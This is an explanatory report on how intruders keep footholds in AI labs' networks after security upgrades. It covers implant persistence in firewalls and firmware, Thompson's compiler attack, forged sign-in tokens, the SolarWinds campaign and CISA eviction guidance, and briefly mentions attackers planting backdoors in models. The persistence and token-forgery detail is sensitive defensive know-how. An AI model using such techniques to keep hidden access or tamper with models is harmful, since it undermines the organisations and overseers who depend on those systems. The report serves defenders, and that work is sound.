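# Network intrusions at AI labs that predate security upgrades and survive them

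## Why later security may not undo an earlier intrusion

A network intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's computers. Some intruders take what they came for and leave, but others establish a foothold, which is anything that lets them remain or return. A foothold can be malicious code planted on a machine, a working password, a forged identity that the network accepts, or a staff member who cooperates with them. It can still work after the organisation fixes the weakness that first let the intruder in.

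Earlier intrusions are a particular concern for the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of them had a start-up's security not long ago, as Dean (2025) points out in *Security Forecast*, and they are now under pressure to withstand national intelligence services. Upgrading security protects a lab against the next attempt, but it may not undo one that succeeded two years earlier. A good part of the case for securing labs early depends on whether upgrades can undo past intrusions.

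### What a lab has to protect

The best-known asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains that stealing them spares a thief the cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use the weights, the thief needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

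Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to train or run models better. These are hard to guard because they aren't kept in one place. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), found them in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and noted that some of the most valuable could be learned from an overheard phone call. In Dean's forecast, a thief would have to move about two terabytes to take a leading model's weights, but only about a kilobyte to take an important part of a month's new secrets. Stolen weights can be used at once but provide only one model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it.

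Training data is a less obvious target for theft, since much of it comes from public sources or commercial suppliers who will sell to others, but attackers could tamper with it. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, count a lab's inputs among its critical assets because an attacker could use them to poison a model or build a hidden behaviour into it. The integrity of the models therefore needs protection in its own right. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, considers malicious modification and sabotage alongside theft, and observes that a foreign state could plant a backdoor for use in wartime without reducing the company's peacetime profits. The company might therefore have little commercial reason to look for it.

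### Hardening and eviction

Hardening makes future intrusion or theft more difficult, through changes such as patching software, tightening access rules and vetting staff. Eviction removes every foothold an intruder has, so that the intruder must break in again. Security engineers treat the two as different jobs. MITRE's *Harden*, an entry in a public catalogue of defensive techniques, lists 55 ways to make attacks more difficult, including multi-factor authentication, disk encryption and software updates. It describes hardening as generally done before a system goes live. MITRE's *Evict* is a separate entry with 19 techniques, including revoking credentials, erasing disks and terminating processes.

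For example, an intruder might use a flaw in a lab's remote-access server to get in in March, then create an administrator account with an ordinary-looking name. If the lab installs the vendor's patch in June, nobody can enter through the flaw any more, but the patch doesn't remove the account, so the intruder can still log in.

System administrators have long known that fixing a flaw may not remove an attacker who has already used it. Johansson, in *Help*, a Microsoft column from 2004, wrote that "you can't clean a compromised system by patching it", because the attacker has probably set up several other ways back in. This became US government policy in June 2026, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the defence of federal civilian networks, issued a directive on patching. According to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and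 Timelines* (2026), the directive sets aggressive deadlines for fixing flaws and requires forensic analysis after the patch. *Patching Is Not Remediation. CISA Just Made That Federal Policy*, a commentary by the security vendor Elastio, quotes the agency's reason: "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor." By Elastio's account, agencies must patch and check for an existing compromise within the same 72 hours. The directive applies to federal civilian agencies, not AI labs.

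A big enough effort to harden a network may also evict some intruders by accident. MITRE classes regular password changes as hardening, but a lab that changes every password also locks out anyone relying on an old one. Replacing all the laptops, or moving research to a new data centre, could have the same effect. It would be rash to count on this, because an intruder with several footholds keeps access if even one of them survives.

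### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of how secure a lab is or should be mostly use a scale that RAND published in 2024 for protecting model weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND defined by its people, time and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same classes when they extended the scale to algorithmic secrets.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
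|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers trying targets at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
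| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND says only that a system at SL5, its highest security level, "could plausibly" be claimed to thwart most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 it judged that level not yet achievable. Its experts disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

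In RAND's definitions, the outside attackers of the first three classes begin with no access to the organisation. A criminal group that got into a lab at SL1 and kept a foothold is therefore harder to stop than the one SL3 is meant to stop, even though its skills and budget are the same. RAND allowed for this in part. Its SL3 measures include frequent checks for signs of compromise, and at SL4 the checks become continuous on every device with access. A lab that followed all these measures would at least search for existing intruders, but searching might not remove them, and the lab could adopt most of the other measures without disturbing anyone already inside.

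### The argument in five premises

Put as a chain, the case for worrying about early intrusions runs like this:

1. Capable attackers enter a lab before it hardens.
2. Hardening closes ways in, but it does not remove what is already inside.
3. Removal requires finding every foothold, or else rebuilding systems from sources the intruder could not have altered.
4. Some losses cannot be reversed at all.
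5. So securing a lab late costs more than securing it early.

The least certain part of this argument is whether attackers got in early. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, state that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading US lab, and suspect other powers of having done the same. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab staff and former state hackers, but they offer no evidence that outsiders can check. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that the intrusions didn't happen, because RAND's national security interviewees said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also wrote that most advanced intruders persist for years before discovery, but the work it cites is a study of how long undisclosed software flaws last, which is a related but different quantity.

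There is much better evidence that hardening leaves old footholds in place, at least when the foothold is code or a password, as the patching example shows. The evidence is thinner when the foothold is a person. In Dean's scenario, a lab cuts off most of its staff's access to secrets in 2027, but one Chinese spy remains inside until August of that year. The scenario is a forecast that illustrates what the premise would look like.

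The fullest public guidance on removing intruders followed the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020, in which attackers reached US agencies and companies through a tampered software update. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* divides the work into preparation, eviction and checking afterwards. The eviction phase includes rebuilding devices and systems, and CISA considered every step necessary for one category of affected network. CISA's *SolarWinds and AD M365 Compromise Risk Decisions for Leaders* warned executives that full eviction would be costly and complex, and that an incomplete job would leave them exposed to long-term undetected activity. Missing even one foothold may leave the intruder in the network. CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced a web application intended to make the work more systematic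 by building an eviction plan from a database of countermeasures.

Later security also cannot recover files that have already been copied to strangers' machines, so a lab might remove an intruder completely and still have lost what mattered. By the time RAND wrote, it knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked irreversibly. Its references are to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

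People most often confuse two claims when they discuss cost. Harris and Harris write that security "can't be bolted on later". Edouard Harris, quoted in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, fears that dozens of data centres will be impossible to retrofit to the required standard, and Thiergart and colleagues give a similar reason for starting SL5 work years ahead. These claims are about construction and procurement, and would hold even for a lab that had never had an intruder. The intrusion argument adds the search, the rebuilding and the permanent losses that a lab faces because someone may have broken in before the upgrade. A lab could face these even if its facilities were easy to retrofit.

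Starting early also has drawbacks. RAND's higher security levels reduce productivity and hinder collaboration, and Nevo concedes that a company that invests heavily in security on its own puts itself at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. He proposes developing the tools now and deciding later when to deploy them. That addresses the problem of building defences but does less about intrusions, because a defence keeps no one out until it is deployed.

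### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows how much the early years can matter. Its numbers are all made up for illustration.

Suppose that a capable attacker has a 20% chance each year of getting into a poorly defended lab, and that no intruder ever leaves. After four years, the chance that an intruder is inside is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The lab then improves its security, which cuts the yearly chance of entry to 2%. Two years later, the chance that an intruder is inside is 1 − (0.8⁴ × 0.98²), or 61%. If the yearly chance of entry had been 2% for all six years, the chance of an intruder would be 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%.

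After a tenfold improvement in security, the chance of an intruder was slightly higher than on the day of the upgrade. Even if the upgrade had blocked every new intrusion, the chance would have stayed at 59%. The upgrade still helped, because six years at 20% a year would have given 74%. Hardening late lowered the chance by 13 percentage points, compared with 63 if the lab had hardened from the start.

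This estimate depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the years are independent, so a year without an intrusion doesn't change the chance of one the next year. Real labs probably differ in ways that persist. If half of all labs faced a 40% yearly chance and the other half faced none, the average would still be 20% in the first year, but after four years only 44% of labs would have an intruder, because the same vulnerable labs face the risk every year. Dependence can also raise that share, since an attacker who fails one year may learn enough to succeed the next.

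The other assumption, that no intruder leaves, matters more. Intruders lose interest, their tools break, and defenders sometimes find them. If an intruder who is inside at the start of a year has a 30% chance of losing access during it, the chance that the lab has an intruder is about 38% after four years and 21% after six, compared with 6% after six years for a lab that was secure from the beginning. The gap is then 15 points instead of 50, and it keeps shrinking with time. Deliberately evicting intruders at the time of the upgrade could reduce the risk further. If eviction worked four times in five and no intruder left otherwise, the six-year figures would be 15% for the lab that upgraded and 11% for the one that was secure from the beginning.

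On these numbers, reliable eviction removes most of the added risk from hardening late, but nearly all of that risk remains if eviction rarely works. Eviction only removes footholds, though. However quickly the lab evicts intruders, there is still a 61% chance that somebody got in at some point during the six years, and an intruder who copied the weights in the second year keeps the copy.

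## Implants that survive patches, restarts and reinstallation

An implant is malicious code that an intruder plants to keep access to a machine. Whether it survives a clean-up depends mainly on which part of the machine it occupies. A patch replaces some of a program's files, a restart clears the machine's working memory, and reinstalling the operating system overwrites most of the disk, but each leaves code elsewhere on the machine in place.

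Applications, such as an email server, run on top of the operating system, which controls files, memory and user accounts. Firmware, the layer below, is software on the machine's chips that runs before the operating system starts. Firewalls and other network devices have the same layers, but their owners can rarely inspect them. Build tools turn programmers' source code into software a machine can run, and an implant in a build tool can add malicious code to everything the tool produces.

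| Where the implant is | Ordinary clean-up that leaves it in place | What usually removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Patching the flaw that let the attacker in; restarting | Deleting the program and installing a clean copy |
| Operating system | Patching; restarting; changing passwords; reinstalling a single application | Erasing the disk and reinstalling from clean media |
| Network device | Patching; sometimes restarting by command | Reinstalling the device's whole software image, or replacing the device |
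| Firmware | Reinstalling the operating system; replacing the disk | Rewriting the chip from a verified copy, or replacing the hardware |
| Build tools | Recompiling clean source code with the same tools | Rebuilding the tools with others of independent origin, then rebuilding everything made with them |

The last column assumes that the attacker has no other foothold from which to reinstall the implant. These steps also would not repair a tampered model or dataset, which a lab would probably restore from its own backups.

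### Barracuda's email gateways

Barracuda Networks sells an appliance that scans its customers' incoming email. From 10 October 2022, attackers sent messages with attachments that exploited a flaw in the scanner, giving them access to the appliance when it checked the attachment. Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), who investigated for the security firm Mandiant, concluded in *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* that the attackers were spying for China. The emails looked like clumsy spam, probably so that analysts would ignore them. One of the attackers' tools altered the operating system to hide chosen programs from the list of running programs, so an administrator using the appliance's own commands would not see them.

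Barracuda discovered the activity on 19 May 2023 and began issuing patches within two days. Between 22 and 24 May the attackers targeted victims in at least 16 countries and rewrote parts of their implants to defeat the clean-up. On 6 June Barracuda abandoned repair in a notice that the Australian response team AusCERT reproduced: "Impacted ESG appliances must be immediately replaced regardless of patch version level." ITPro's *Barracuda Networks says hacked devices "must be immediately replaced" despite patches* noted that the company offered no further explanation at the time.

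Mandiant explained much of this that August. TechTarget's *Mandiant reveals new backdoors used in Barracuda ESG attacks* reports that the attackers had prepared for the response with an implant, DEPTHCHARGE, designed to disrupt attempts to restore an appliance from backups. They deployed it quickly to selected victims once Barracuda recommended replacing the appliances. Yet Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had used the original flaw to compromise a new appliance after the patch. The patch prevented new break-ins through that flaw but did not remove attackers who were already inside, as the second premise of the argument would predict.

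Replacing the appliance didn't always end the intrusion either. Some emails stored on it contained plain-text passwords, which the attackers used to log in to victims' webmail, in several cases at the first attempt. Mandiant thought they did this to keep reading the mailboxes after the clean-up.

### FIRESTARTER and the power cord

FIRESTARTER is an implant for Cisco firewalls, which filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. CISA found it after noticing suspicious connections on a firewall at a US federal agency. According to CISA's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026), published jointly with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the attackers probably exploited one or both of two flaws in early September 2025. They installed FIRESTARTER before 25 September, the day CISA ordered agencies to patch. The agency then installed the patches. In March 2026 the attackers came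 back through the implant, without needing either flaw, and reloaded a tool called LINE VIPER that they had used the previous autumn.

Restarting the firewall would not have removed the implant. Cisco Talos, the manufacturer's threat-research group, explains that a restart command sends running programs a shutdown signal, and that FIRESTARTER responds by saving a copy of itself and setting it to run at start-up. Once it is running again, it deletes the copy and restores the original start-up list, leaving little on the disk to find. A power cut does remove the implant, because programs receive no shutdown signal and FIRESTARTER is lost from memory before it can save a copy.

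Cisco told customers that the shutdown, reboot and reload commands would not clear the implant, but that unplugging the device would. It didn't recommend unplugging, because a sudden loss of power can corrupt the disk. It preferred reimaging, which overwrites all of the device's software. CISA's report, by contrast, describes unplugging as the only way to remove the implant's persistence. Talos agrees with Cisco that reimaging works, and adds that on some devices an administrator can stop the malicious process and then restart the device. Since Cisco makes the firewalls, its account of what reimaging overwrites is probably more reliable.

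Pulling the plug also erases the device's memory, which holds the best evidence of what the intruder was running. CISA told federal agencies to send it a copy of the memory first and not to unplug anything until it told them to. By contrast, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud companies to serve the government, gave providers until 29 April, six days after the announcement, to unplug their public-facing devices of the affected series. The order included devices on which the provider had found no sign of the implant, which was reasonable because the implant is hard to detect. Cisco warned that the attackers could change the name of the process it told customers to look for, and CISA wrote that FIRESTARTER produces no events that standard monitoring would record.

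Removing FIRESTARTER leaves the attackers with whatever LINE VIPER had already exposed, which at the federal agency included administrators' credentials and private keys. After a confirmed compromise, Cisco advises trusting nothing in the device's configuration and regenerating every key and certificate.

The public evidence for FIRESTARTER is limited. When CISA published its report, it had seen the implant successfully installed on only one type of device, a Cisco Firepower running one of the two possible software systems. But network devices are a good place for attackers to persist, because owners usually can't run their own monitoring software on them and must rely on checks that the vendor supplies. In 2024, after attackers tried to persist on Ivanti's remote-access appliances, Mandiant directed owners to a new version of Ivanti's checking tool.

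### Below the operating system

NCSC's *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* describes a related implant in older Cisco firewalls. RayInitiator is malicious code in the boot loader, the small program that starts the operating system, and it survives restarts and firmware upgrades. The affected models lack secure boot, which checks that start-up code carries the manufacturer's signature. All the models the NCSC saw attackers target had reached the end of vendor support or would do so by 30 September 2025.

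An update can remove an implant even at this level, if the people who wrote the update knew about it. NCSC New Zealand's *Multiple vulnerabilities affecting Cisco ASA devices* explains that two later Cisco releases check the boot loader the first time the device starts after the upgrade, and that the device restarts into a clean system if the check fails. CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls* reported that Cisco also released software in 2026 that addresses FIRESTARTER's persistence method. "Patching does not evict" is still a good general rule, because exceptions like these come only after somebody has discovered the implant and reported it to the vendor. A lab among the first victims would get no benefit from them until then.

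Attackers can also put implants in the firmware of ordinary computers. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, an implant that a group widely linked to Russian military intelligence had written to the chip holding a computer's start-up code. The implant could survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the hard disk. Removing it meant rewriting the chip or, failing that, replacing the motherboard.

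### Operation Highland

In June 2026 the incident-response firm Sygnia published its investigation of an intrusion that it called Operation Highland. The victim was an unnamed operator of critical infrastructure, and the intruder was Velvet Ant, a group that Sygnia links to China. Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* quotes the findings at length. Velvet Ant had altered the software that decides who may log in to the organisation's Linux machines, and had done so in three ways:

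- It replaced a component that checks passwords. Sygnia found nine versions of the replacement. Some accepted a secret password, and others also recorded the names and passwords of everyone who logged in.
- It replaced the programs that administrators use to reach machines remotely, so that these recorded credentials and every command typed.
- It added its own keys to the lists of keys that the servers accepted, which gave it a way in without any password.

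Changing passwords, usually one of the first things defenders do, was useless here and possibly harmful. The added keys would have kept working even after every password was changed, and the altered software would have recorded the new passwords as people began to use them. The Hacker News (2026) therefore advises removing the backdoor before resetting anything.

Administrators needed the compromised programs to log in and repair the machines. A replacement that didn't fit a machine exactly could lock them out, and on critical infrastructure that might cause an outage. The servers ran several versions of Linux, so no single replacement would work on all of them. Mitchell (2026), in *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016*, adds that most of the affected machines had no internet access, so the team could not download clean software directly. Sygnia built a laboratory to rehearse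 the repair, examined each machine beforehand, and tested logins immediately after each replacement.

The network's isolation had made the clean-up harder without keeping the intruders out. They had taken over an internet-facing web server and passed commands through it to machines further inside. The network evidently had an outside connection, so it was not truly air-gapped, although *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) describes it that way. AI labs that plan to keep model weights on isolated networks could also have a forgotten connection, and a shortage of trustworthy software on the inside when they need to repair something.

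Accounts of the case usually say that Velvet Ant stayed for about ten years. The earliest traces date from 2016, and Sygnia's lead investigator mentions a keystroke log more than five years old. These show a very long presence but don't prove that the group had working access in every year between. Outsiders can't check the details because Sygnia has not named the victim, but the general pattern fits the group's earlier behaviour. The Hacker News reports that Velvet Ant moves to less closely watched equipment each time defenders find one of its footholds. In 2024 it used load balancers, which spread traffic between servers, and then network switches. The switch flaw it exploited works only for someone who already has administrator access, so it helped the group stay in a network rather than get into one.

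### Thompson's compiler

Velvet Ant replaced the login software on each machine, so installing a clean copy would remove the backdoor. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described an attack in which a login program built from clean source code would still have a backdoor.

The attack relies on the compiler, the build tool that translates source code, which people can read, into an executable, which the machine runs. A compiler is itself a program with source code, and programmers normally build each new version of it using the previous version. Thompson's attack has four steps:

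1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever the compiler translates the login program, it adds a secret password. The login program's own source code remains clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code can find the trick.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler translates a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source code once and installs the resulting executable as the official compiler.
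4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source code.

Now the source code of both programs is clean, so reading it can't reveal the attack. But an administrator who rebuilds the compiler from that code has to use the existing compiler, which puts both changes back. The new compiler then adds the secret password to the next login program it compiles. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself", and pointed out that someone could use the same technique in lower-level tools or in the hardware's own instructions.

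### Wheeler's reply and reproducible builds

David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, published a test for Thompson's attack in 2005 and developed it in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The test needs a second compiler, preferably one written by different people.

Call the suspect compiler's executable A, its source code s, and the second compiler T. Write A(s) for the executable that A produces when it translates s. In the simplest case A is a compiler that reproduces itself, so that A(s) = A. The tester then does three things:

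1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, which gives B = T(s).
2. Compile the same source code again with the result, which gives C = B(s).
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

Compiling the source code s with a second compiler, T, produces B, which will not look like the compiler being tested, A, because T chooses different machine instructions. But if A is a faithful build of s, A and B both behave as s prescribes, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Compiling s with B then gives C = B(s) = A(s) = A, and the files match. If A contains Thompson's changes and T doesn't, B and C are both clean, so C doesn't match A. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC, which is among the most widely used in the world, and a small compiler that somebody had corrupted on purpose. The test detected the corruption.

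T may have bugs, or even backdoors, provided that they don't affect the translation of s. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways, and the tester can make that harder by repeating the test with a third compiler. The method also assumes that the same input always gives the same output, that s really is the source code of A, and that the computer running the comparison hasn't been compromised. Most importantly, a match proves only that the executable corresponds to its source code, so the test will still pass if the attacker wrote a backdoor into s and left it there.

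Reproducible builds apply a similar idea to software in general. Developers remove accidental differences, such as time stamps, from the build process, so that anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. If an intruder tampers with the software on the developer's build server, the copies other people compile will not match the official one. This check is easier than Wheeler's, but it works only if someone compares the files and the shared tools are clean, because a corrupted compiler that everyone uses would produce matching corrupted files.

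Neither method helps when the published code is itself malicious. In 2024 a trusted maintainer of XZ Utils, compression software that most Linux systems include, turned out to have hidden a backdoor in its official source packages. An independent rebuild from those packages would have reproduced the backdoor. Wheeler's test also requires the compiler's source code, and some of the software that prepares programs for Nvidia's AI chips is closed-source. A lab that relies on those chips therefore has to trust some of its build tools without this check.

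### How much deep implants matter

Most intruders don't do anything this elaborate. Writing an implant for one model of firewall or one kind of chip is slow, and a mistake can disable the device and alert its owner. Using a stolen password is easier. For example, TechTarget reports that attackers in the Barracuda campaign compromised about 5% of the appliances worldwide and that Mandiant saw DEPTHCHARGE on about 2.64% of those. That is about one in 760 of all the appliances. Thompson's attack is rarer still, and the public record contains no clear case of spies using its full, self-reproducing form.

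The average victim is a poor guide to a leading AI lab, however, because the attackers saved DEPTHCHARGE for the targets they cared about most, which were government bodies and technology companies. *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), by CISA, NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes another malware family that China's state hackers use for long-term persistence. The counts also include only the implants that somebody found, and deeper ones are harder to find. That is a reason to treat one in 38 as a minimum for Barracuda's victims, but not to assume any particular higher number.

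The methods may also spread. A security instructor told Muncaster that criminals who hijack computers to mine cryptocurrency have long used altered versions of the same remote-login software. Other interviewees said AI would reduce the skill and time needed for an operation like Velvet Ant's. These are opinions, though the first refers to something that has already happened.

Deep implants are rare, so erasing and reinstalling is probably enough to evict an intruder from most machines after most intrusions. Even Velvet Ant's altered login programs were ordinary files on a disk, which a full reinstallation from clean media would have overwritten. But those files would have survived any number of patches and password changes, so an intruder doesn't need a firmware implant to outlast hardening. A lab that suspects a criminal gang can reasonably stop at reinstalling. If it suspects a state intelligence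 service, it has to decide which machines are important enough to replace, probably without ever learning whether their firmware was clean.

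## Stolen credentials, forged identities and the SolarWinds intrusion

Reinstalling a machine from clean media removes most implants, but an intruder who can log in like an employee doesn't need one. Patches and firewalls don't stop a login with a valid credential, because it exploits no flaw and uses the same connection as the staff. The intruder is also harder to spot. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert first issued in December 2020, explains that defenders have to look for activity outside a user's normal duties, such as a human resources account opening a database of cyber threats.

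Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password much less useful because it requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. But some credentials let an intruder skip that check.

### What revokes a stolen credential

| Credential | What a thief can do with it | What leaves it working | What revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Log in as one person, if no second factor is needed | Patching; rebuilding the person's laptop | Changing it to something unrelated |
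| Session token | Continue a session that the user has already opened | In many systems, changing the password | Ending all of the user's sessions, or waiting for the token to expire |
| Service account credential | Act as a program, with the program's permissions | Changing every employee's password | Deleting each password, key and certificate attached to the account |
| Signing key | Issue tokens in anyone's name | Changing passwords; requiring a second factor | Replacing the key and making every service reject the old one |

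Volexity, a security firm that had dealt with the SolarWinds intruders before anyone knew of the wider campaign, warns in *Dark Halo Leverages SolarWinds Compromise to Breach Organizations* (2020) against choosing a new password that resembles the old one. Someone who knows that the last password was a season and a year can probably guess the next.

A website gives the browser a session token after a successful login, so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies the token can take over the session without facing the second-factor check, because the user has already passed it. Tokens expire, some within an hour and others after weeks, so a stolen one usually gives only brief access unless the thief uses it to obtain longer-lasting access.

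Programs log in through service accounts, and an AI lab has many of them because training jobs, data pipelines and software agents all have to run without a person present. A program can't answer a prompt on a phone, so these accounts often have no second factor, and administrators may leave their passwords unchanged for years for fear of breaking something. CISA's alert recommends random passwords of more than 25 characters for such accounts, changed at least every 90 days. Changing the password wouldn't remove a credential that an intruder had added, because one service account can hold several credentials at once. If the original still works, the program runs normally and its owner has no reason to look for others.

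### How a stolen signing key forges an identity

Most large organisations use single sign-on, in which one identity system checks users on behalf of many services. A normal login has four steps:

1. The employee gives the identity system a password and a second factor.
2. The identity system writes a short statement of who the user is, how the user proved it and when the statement expires. It signs the statement with a private key. The statement and signature together form a token.
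3. The employee's browser passes the token to a service, such as email.
4. The service checks the signature with the matching public key and, if it is valid, admits the user.

The statement is signed with a private key, and the service admits the user if the signature verifies against the matching public key. The service does not check the password or the second factor at this step. An intruder who has copied the private key can write any statement, including one that names the chief executive and records that she passed a second-factor check, and sign it validly. CISA's alert calls these forged tokens "unauthorized but valid", and the service cannot tell them from real ones by their signatures.

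Resetting passwords doesn't help, because the intruder skips the step where the identity system checks them. Giving every employee a better second factor fails for the same reason. Deleting an account may stop tokens in that user's name, but the intruder can forge them in another user's name. The organisation has to create a new key and make every service stop accepting the old one. Microsoft's widely used sign-in server can keep an old certificate in reserve beside the new one, so the usual advice is to replace the certificate twice in quick succession.

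Signing keys are hard to steal. The SolarWinds intruders first needed administrator privileges in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the users and computers on a network. An organisation can also keep the key in a hardware module that signs statements but never releases the key. An intruder with enough control could still use the module to sign forgeries, but only while inside the network.

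Forged tokens can also leave traces. CISA advised looking for tokens that had no matching login at the identity system, lacked second-factor details, or lasted 24 hours where one hour was normal. A careful forger can give a token a normal lifetime, but a missing login is harder to hide. To detect one, investigators have to compare the identity system's logs with the cloud service's, and some of Microsoft's licences at the time did not include all the relevant logs.

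A stolen key can stay useful for years if nobody discovers the theft. In 2023 a Chinese group forged tokens for Microsoft's email service with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys in 2021 and did not know how or when the group had obtained this one.

### From SolarWinds to its customers

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors and manages computer networks. Customers usually give Orion extensive privileges because it has to reach almost everything on the network, so compromising it was a good way to get into many organisations at once.

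SolarWinds said in January 2021 that the attackers had first compromised its development systems on 4 September 2019 (Krebs on Security, 2021). In May it moved the date back, saying that the intruders had been inside for nine months before their first test in October 2019, according to TechTarget. *Cybersecurity* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, accordingly puts the entry as early as January 2019. SolarWinds' investigators had therefore initially missed about the first eight months of the intrusion.

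The intruders put an implant called Sunspot into the systems on which SolarWinds built Orion, to insert a second piece of malicious code, Sunburst, into the finished product without the developers noticing. In October 2019 an Orion update carried harmless test code. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the insertion of Sunburst to 20 February 2020. SolarWinds then signed the altered software with its genuine certificate, so a customer who checked the signature would have found nothing wrong.

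In June 2020 the intruders removed Sunburst from SolarWinds' build systems. Customers who had already installed an altered update still had the backdoor.

GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) gives SolarWinds' estimate that nearly 18,000 customers received an altered update. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* quotes the company's later estimate that fewer than 100 of them were hacked through Sunburst. Many customers had downloaded the update without installing it, and some had installed it on isolated networks from which Sunburst could not contact its operators. The rest were exposed, but the attackers chose only a few of them. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) counts nine federal agencies among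 the targets.

The figure of fewer than 100 does not cover all the campaign's victims. CISA was also investigating forged tokens at organisations where it had found no affected copy of Orion, and in some cases the intruders had got in by guessing passwords or using poorly protected administrator accounts.

Several companies came close to discovering the campaign earlier. Volexity investigated a break-in at a US think tank in July 2020 and suspected its SolarWinds server, but couldn't establish how the attackers had used it. Several restarts before Volexity arrived had also erased much of the evidence. SolarWinds later identified two customer complaints that were probably related. It had investigated one with the customer and two security companies, but they hadn't found the cause.

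The security firm FireEye found the backdoor after detecting intruders in its own network in November 2020. Its executives later said the first clue was an unfamiliar phone registered as an employee's second login factor. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, and the news became public the next day. In April 2021 the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, as the perpetrator. US intelligence agencies had high confidence in that attribution.

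### Why disabling Sunburst was not enough

Sunburst began by contacting an internet address that the attackers controlled. By 15 December 2020, Microsoft and other companies had taken over the address, so Sunburst could no longer receive instructions through it. The takeover protected the thousands of customers whom the attackers had not yet exploited, but CISA warned that it would probably not end intrusions in which the attackers had already moved to other channels.

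In those networks the attackers had turned to the identity system. CISA's alert describes three methods that didn't depend on Orion:

- They stole the signing certificate and forged tokens, mainly to read email.
- They added their own credentials to the service accounts of existing applications in Microsoft's cloud.
- They added new "federation trusts", which instruct a network to accept identities vouched for by an outside server. The attackers could then log in through a server that the victim had never seen.

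Uninstalling Orion would have left all three in place. CISA therefore concluded that, once an intruder had administrators' credentials or was forging tokens, fixing individual machines and accounts would probably not remove the intruder. The organisation had to rebuild its identity system, and "in many cases, a full rebuild of the environment is the safest action".

SolarWinds' customers also had to decide whether to use Orion again. The National Security Agency examined a later version and verified that the known malicious code was gone. *ED 21-01*, the CISA emergency directive that governed the federal response, nevertheless warned that the intruders had probably learned enough about Orion's code to find other flaws in it, which removing the backdoor would not fix.

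### CISA's eviction guidance

The directive bound federal civilian agencies. It did not apply to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or other national security systems, and private companies could follow it or not as they chose. CISA divided networks into three categories:

- Category 1 networks had never run an affected version of Orion.
- Category 2 networks had run one, but a forensic investigation had shown that Sunburst did nothing more than make its first contact.
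- Category 3 networks had run one and showed signs that the attackers had gone further. CISA's alert also included networks where Sunburst had suddenly fallen silent before 14 December 2020 without any action by the defenders, presumably because the attackers might have switched to another channel.

CISA published its eviction guidance on 14 May 2021, five months after the intrusion was discovered. Every civilian agency with a Category 3 network had to complete the preparation phase. Only those that then found further hostile activity had to complete the eviction and follow-up phases. The deadline was 16 July 2021, or 90 days after any later discovery, and an agency that couldn't meet it had to send CISA a schedule for the remaining work.

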